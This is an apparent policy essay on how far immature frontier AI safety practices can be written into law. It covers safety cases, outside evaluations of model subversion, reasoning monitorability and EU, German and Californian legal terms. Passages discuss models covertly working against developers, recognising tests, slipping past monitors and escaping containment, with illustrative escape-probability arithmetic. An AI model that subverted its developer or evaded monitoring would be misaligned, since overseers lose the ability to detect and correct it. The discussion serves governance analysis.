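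In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful behaviour, and several of the incidents of 2026 occurred in training or testing. The proposal therefore partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late, although architecture and early training come before this stage.

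The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜 reports several procedures that would make paper safety less likely:

- Another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
- The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the run.
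- Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.
- Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time.

A committee could write down these process requirements today, and an inspector could check them. Their clear weakness is that everyone who can veto a run works for the company that wants to complete it. thezvi would also give a veto to the board and members of the technical staff. He thinks an attempted violation should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, as it would in a good near-miss system. In his view, following every guideline would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

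OpenAI is similarly cautious, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November it reported that it had introduced safety cases, but that record is very short and comes from a single developer that was still revising its guidelines.

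### Immature evidence in a mature format

A well-organised safety case can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer estimates that a model attempts something dangerous in one training run out of 100, that monitoring misses 10% of such attempts, and that containment fails to stop 10%. Multiplying these figures gives one undetected escape in 10,000 runs. But if the attempts that the monitor misses are the same ones that containment fails to stop, the figure is one in 1,000. And if the one-in-100 estimate comes from tests that the model recognised as tests, it could be too low. The calculation is useful because it exposes the assumptions, but the result is only as reliable as those assumptions.

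In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from within the company, partly to complement its safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six there for four months. Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions. Each claim depends on evidence of uncertain quality:

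| Claim | What could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | Faulty rewards that nobody noticed |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Models that recognise the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Attempts that the monitors missed |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A further fall in monitorability |

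The third claim also depends on the fourth, because a clean record is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt. Another of the four organisations, Goodfire, will use interpretability to study training runs, which could provide evidence that does not depend on what the models write.

The terms of access are better than no outside assessment, but they leave OpenAI some control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

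A regulator could already require a developer to submit a safety case in a common format, obtain an independent review and list the assumptions the case depends on. The developer should also have to reopen the case when an assumption fails. OpenAI's guidelines include such a rule, which requires pausing all affected training runs when a newly discovered problem might invalidate a case. A case that relied on the monitorability of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could not simply be reused for Astra.

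## What kind of rule fits a practice that passes only some tests?

Most safety practices for frontier AI pass some of the five tests and fail others. Legislators would leave nearly all of these practices out of the law if they required a pass on all five, and would codify guesses if they ignored the failures. Some people would codify nothing until it is mature. Others think a grave danger justifies rules while engineers are still arguing about the remedy.

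### Gate or precaution?

The best reason for requiring a practice to be mature before codifying it is that codifying a weak method can make it hard to challenge. The presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) also covers general-purpose models. If a harmonised standard prescribed a poor test, the authorities would have to presume that a developer who followed it had met the corresponding obligations. NIST expects firms to ignore a premature standard if it is voluntary, but they are unlikely to ignore one that offers this protection.

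The EU may have asked for standards too early. Smith wrote in a newsletter on the AI Act's standards that the regulator was requesting them "in areas where there is no existing state of the art". With no experience to draw on, a committee would have to invent a practice and approve it at the same time.

The case for acting early starts from the size of the possible harm. According to Marburger, German law generally demands more effort to prevent greater damage. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies a similar idea to AI. Companies that sign it recognise that the precautionary principle is important where the data do not yet allow a full assessment of a risk. They also accept that they should consider current trends in research and adoption when identifying risks.

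Requiring a track record is least reasonable for the worst accidents, because legislators would have to wait for people to die in them before acting. California's SB 53, for example, addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Suppose an industry has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. An unproven safeguard costs $10 million a year and has a 50% chance of halving the risk. Requiring it would reduce the expected loss by $25 million a year, $15 million more than it costs, so waiting for proof would be a mistake.

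But a safeguard that doesn't work might also make firms careless or displace a better one. If that raised the risk by 20%, the net gain would fall to $5 million a year. The rule would break even at an increase of 30%, and at 50% it would lose $10 million a year. Acting early is therefore easier to justify when a useless rule would only waste money than when it would crowd out better protection. A useless duty to isolate a test environment would probably only waste money, while a useless official pass mark would probably crowd out better protection.

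### A duty can come before a method

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Supporters of a gate object to prescribing an unproven method, while supporters of precaution want firms to have a duty to control the danger. A law can impose that duty without prescribing a method, as the highest German level, the state of science and technology, shows. The Atomic Energy Act, which the Federal Constitutional Court upheld in Kalkar, uses this standard and names no valve, test or pass mark, so it can require strict control of a danger for which engineers have no settled remedy.

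Under this solution, the highest level still requires tested findings, but the precautionary principle in the EU code applies even where data are missing or poor.

The highest level also relies on licensing, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model. Without that requirement, an authority may learn only after the release that the precautions were inadequate, so the same open duty protects the public less well.

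### Matching the rule to the failed test

Several kinds of rule are weaker than a full technical standard, and the test that a practice fails helps indicate which kind suits it. The matching below is a proposal based on how a practice fails each test, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Failed test | Form of rule that suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A duty to disclose, or a technical report | Firms may openly disclose poor practice |
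| Validated measure | A process requirement | Firms may complete the steps without becoming safer |
| Stable threat model | A stated goal with a review or expiry date | Firms may not know what is enough |
| Track record | A pilot, or a technical specification | Volunteers may be unusually careful |

Standards bodies have document types for subjects that aren't ready for a full standard. A technical report collects information, such as a survey of current methods, and contains no requirements. For example, BSI's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a European project for a technical report that would explain how the AI Act's harmonised standards relate to one another. A technical specification sets requirements for a subject that is still developing or on which the committee can't yet agree a full standard. A publicly available specification is similar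 but meets an urgent need and rests on a narrower consensus.

Under the periodic schedule that ISO will use until May 2027, a committee reviews an international standard within five years and either kind of specification within three. A specification normally lasts six years at most, after which the committee turns it into a standard or withdraws it. Technical reports have no fixed review period.

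If practitioners disagree about a practice, there are no good grounds for a rule that requires one version. A disclosure rule lets each firm keep its own version and lets others compare the results. Suppose ten boiler firms test their valves in ten different ways and have to publish what they find. After a few years, a committee might see that three of the methods catch most of the faults.

If nobody has a validated measure, a pass mark would be arbitrary, but a rule can still require firms to choose a measure, justify it and report the result. The European Commission took a similar approach in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It requested standards under which AI providers select and declare their accuracy metrics and check that the metrics work. The standards should specify particular metrics only where this is justified.

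When a threat is unstable, the rule can state what firms must prevent and let them choose how. It also needs a review date or an expiry date. If nobody acts by that date, a rule due for review stays in force, while one due to expire lapses. A list of approved filters should expire, because an outdated list gives false assurance. The goal itself should only come up for review, because otherwise the protection could lapse when the legislature is deadlocked.

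A practice with no track record needs controlled use, which a pilot can provide. A technical specification gives every participant the same version to try, so their results are comparable. If the practice has not been used outside the laboratory, none of these forms is suitable yet, and the money is better spent on research.

If disagreement led only to a disclosure duty, firms could keep a rule weak by continuing to disagree. The tugboat companies of 1928, for example, could have avoided compulsory radios by disputing their value. A legislator should therefore also consider how serious the harm is. Where it is grave, the law can combine the disclosure duty with an open duty to control the danger, which does not depend on the industry's consent.

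### Trying it on written reasoning

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a demanding case for this proposal, because its value changed within months. In April 2026 the practice fell short on all four tests in the table, so a legislator following the matching would have combined four kinds of rule:

- A developer must be able to detect its agents' prohibited actions in time to stop them, by any effective means. Officials review this goal after a year.
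- Before wide internal use of a new model, the developer measures how well monitors can follow its reasoning, and records the monitor, the scenarios and the length of the output.
- The developer reports the results to a regulator, including any fall from its previous model.
- Several developers try a shared test before anyone sets a minimum level.

Legislators would not have had to rewrite any of these four rules when OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor. The reporting duty would have alerted a regulator to the change, but OpenAI published the result anyway, so the duty would have mattered more for a less open developer.

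The exercise also shows two faults in the matching. One is that a review in April 2027 would have come about seven months after the result. A rule for an unstable threat therefore needs both a review date and events that trigger an earlier review. The EU code already has both. Its signatories must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a framework is no longer adequate, for example because a safeguard has become much less effective.

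The other fault is more serious. A report does not stop a dangerous model, so if the developer has no other way to detect prohibited actions, only the first rule offers any protection. Even that rule needs an authority that can halt use of the model until the developer meets the goal. It is also easy to design a rule that still works after events one already knows about, so a fairer test would be to draft matched rules for several practices now and see in two years which need rewriting.

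### The AI Act on the German ladder

Three texts on AI already use maturity terms, and none of them fits neatly on one German level.

| Text | Nearest German level | Where it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "generally acknowledged state of the art" | Generally acknowledged rules of technology | A new system may have no established practice |
| EU code, "best practice" | Generally acknowledged rules of technology | The practitioners are a handful of companies |
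| EU code, "state of the art" | Between the state of the art and the state of science and technology | The definition does not require proof that a method works |
| SB 53, "industry-consensus best practices" | Generally acknowledged rules of technology, in wording only | Developers must describe their approach, not meet a level |

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants. Article 8(1), quoted in the European Commission's *Article 8*, requires these systems to comply "taking into account" their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Union's *Verordnung 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The wording of Article 8(1) did not change, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk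 AI systems* shows.

The German term clearly mixes the levels. BIO-PRO's *Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz (AI Act)* (2024) gives it as *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*, which combines the adjective from the lowest level with the noun from the middle one. A new safeguard that works well at two companies would probably qualify as *Stand der Technik* but not yet as *allgemein anerkannt*.

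The Commission's request to the standards bodies leans towards the less demanding reading of "state of the art". It uses the Guide 2 definition and adds the condition that the technology be accepted as good practice. Research with "insufficient technological maturity" does not necessarily count. The EU's definition for high-risk systems therefore includes a test of maturity.

That definition is part of an instruction to standards bodies and expires with the request on 28 February 2027. A court interpreting Article 8 could find it persuasive but would not be bound by it. The lowest German level also depends on a trade having enough experience to have proven its methods, and many uses of AI do not yet have that experience.

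### The Code of Practice

The code covers a different group, the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. In September 2026 the page listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

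Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risk at a given time. They define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Signatories recognise that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They may also use methods more innovative than the state of the art.

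"State of the art" therefore sets a much higher standard in the code than in the Commission's request. A promising safeguard that one laboratory has just developed might count as state of the art under the code but be too immature to count under the request. The higher standard is sensible for a frontier developer, because duties limited to accepted practice would lag behind its models.

Still, the German middle level requires trials or other evidence that a method is workable, and the code's definition mentions no such evidence. A method can be at the forefront because it is new rather than good. The code partly makes up for this elsewhere. It stresses continuous assessment of safeguards, and its standard for rigorous model evaluations includes reproducibility and evidence that results reflect behaviour outside the test.

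The code comes closest to the highest German level in its rules on unacceptable risk. If a signatory finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. Under the usual reading of Kalkar, a German authority would similarly refuse a licence if no adequate precaution existed. But the signatory sets the criteria for acceptable risk in its own framework, which a reactor operator can't do, so the code has a similarly strict requirement but no independent judge of whether it is met.

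### California's SB 53

SB 53 refers to maturity in a single item on a list. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It must then comply with the framework, review it at least once a year and justify any material change within 30 days. These requirements apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million whose models exceed a training compute threshold.

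The phrase "industry-consensus" resembles the lowest German level's requirement that most practitioners accept a practice, but it doesn't require proof in practice. A German builder must follow the acknowledged rules, whereas a Californian developer must explain its approach to incorporating best practices. A developer that honestly described a weak approach and kept to it would probably comply with this item. SB 53 is therefore mostly a disclosure rule, and an analysis for the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach".

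Under this matching of rules to practices, disclosure rules suit practices on which developers disagree. The legislature's findings support this choice. It found that frontier safety frameworks are already an industry best practice, but that some developers do not report consistently or sufficiently. The law therefore requires companies to publish a framework, which is the mature part of the practice, and lets them decide the disputed contents.

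ARI, an American advocacy group, criticises this restraint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It wants government agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and enforce the result, and it objects that the law is hard to update. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must give yearly advice on three definitions, but these determine only which models and developers the law covers, not what developers must do. The legislature can also ignore the advice. The criticism is fair for practices that mature later, since the law has no procedure for turning a proven practice from something developers describe into something they must do. Giving an agency that power now would be reasonable if the agency had to explain which tests a practice had passed.

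SB 53 and the code set exact numbers where the number is a policy choice rather than a scientific finding. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The code gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware of their model's involvement. These deadlines may prove too short or too long, but they do not depend on an immature measurement.

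### The cost of open terms

The German complaint about vague legal terms also applies to the AI Act. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as deliberately abstract and therefore hard to implement. Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that legislators are meant to specify the safety outcomes, while standards supply the technical detail.

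This works only if the standards arrive in time. CEN-CENELEC was supposed to finish them by August 2025, but that April it told Euronews (2025) that the work would continue into 2026. In June the Commission nevertheless set 31 August 2025 as the new deadline, ten weeks away. By October the standards bodies had adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

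When no standard exists, a firm must work out its own solution. According to the EU's guide to product rules, as quoted by KAN, manufacturers should rely on "general engineering or scientific knowledge". A boiler maker can find this knowledge in a textbook, but a firm building a new kind of AI agent may find that it does not exist. Large companies can hire lawyers and engineers to make a defensible guess, while small ones may stay out of the market or sell without a justification they can defend.

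The system is also circular where no state of the art exists. Under Recital 121 of the Act, in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, harmonised standards are expected to reflect the state of the art. In these cases the committee's text will in practice create it, and firms will then cite that text as evidence of what the field accepts.

Someone has to decide what an open term means, and that person gains power. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* observes that the private standards bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. For instance, how much error to tolerate in a system that sorts job applicants is partly a question of fairness, which an engineer on a committee has no special authority to answer.

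In the code, the companies have much of this power, because best practice is whatever the providers accept as best. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In a group that small, a few large developers could keep a costly safeguard out of "best practice" by declining to adopt it. The duty to reach the state of the art limits this, since one company's better method can count without the others' acceptance. But it also gives that company a reason to keep quiet about an expensive improvement, because disclosing it might raise its own duty as well as everyone else's.

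Regulators gain power too, and they need staff who can use it well. The chairs wanted the AI safety unit in the European Commission's AI Office to grow to 100 people and asked for a team to follow the newest research. If the regulator can't judge what is at the forefront, it will have to ask the companies it supervises. Courts would have the same difficulty in a dispute. If they deferred to the regulator, as German courts do in nuclear cases, its mistakes would be hard to correct.

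Fixed terms also have drawbacks. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A firm can easily tell whether its model exceeds this threshold, but the threshold may be in the wrong place. The chairs thought it might have been suitable when it captured a handful of models, but cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They recommended updating the threshold and reviewing the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases.

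Legislators can also make open terms more predictable without fixing a method. The code requires signatories to record why they chose a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or a more innovative one. The AI Office can ask for these records, and if it published anonymised examples of reasons it had accepted and rejected, later firms could better predict which reasons it would accept. People outside the standards committees also need access to the standards, because these spell out what the law requires. The Commission's request cites a 2024 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.
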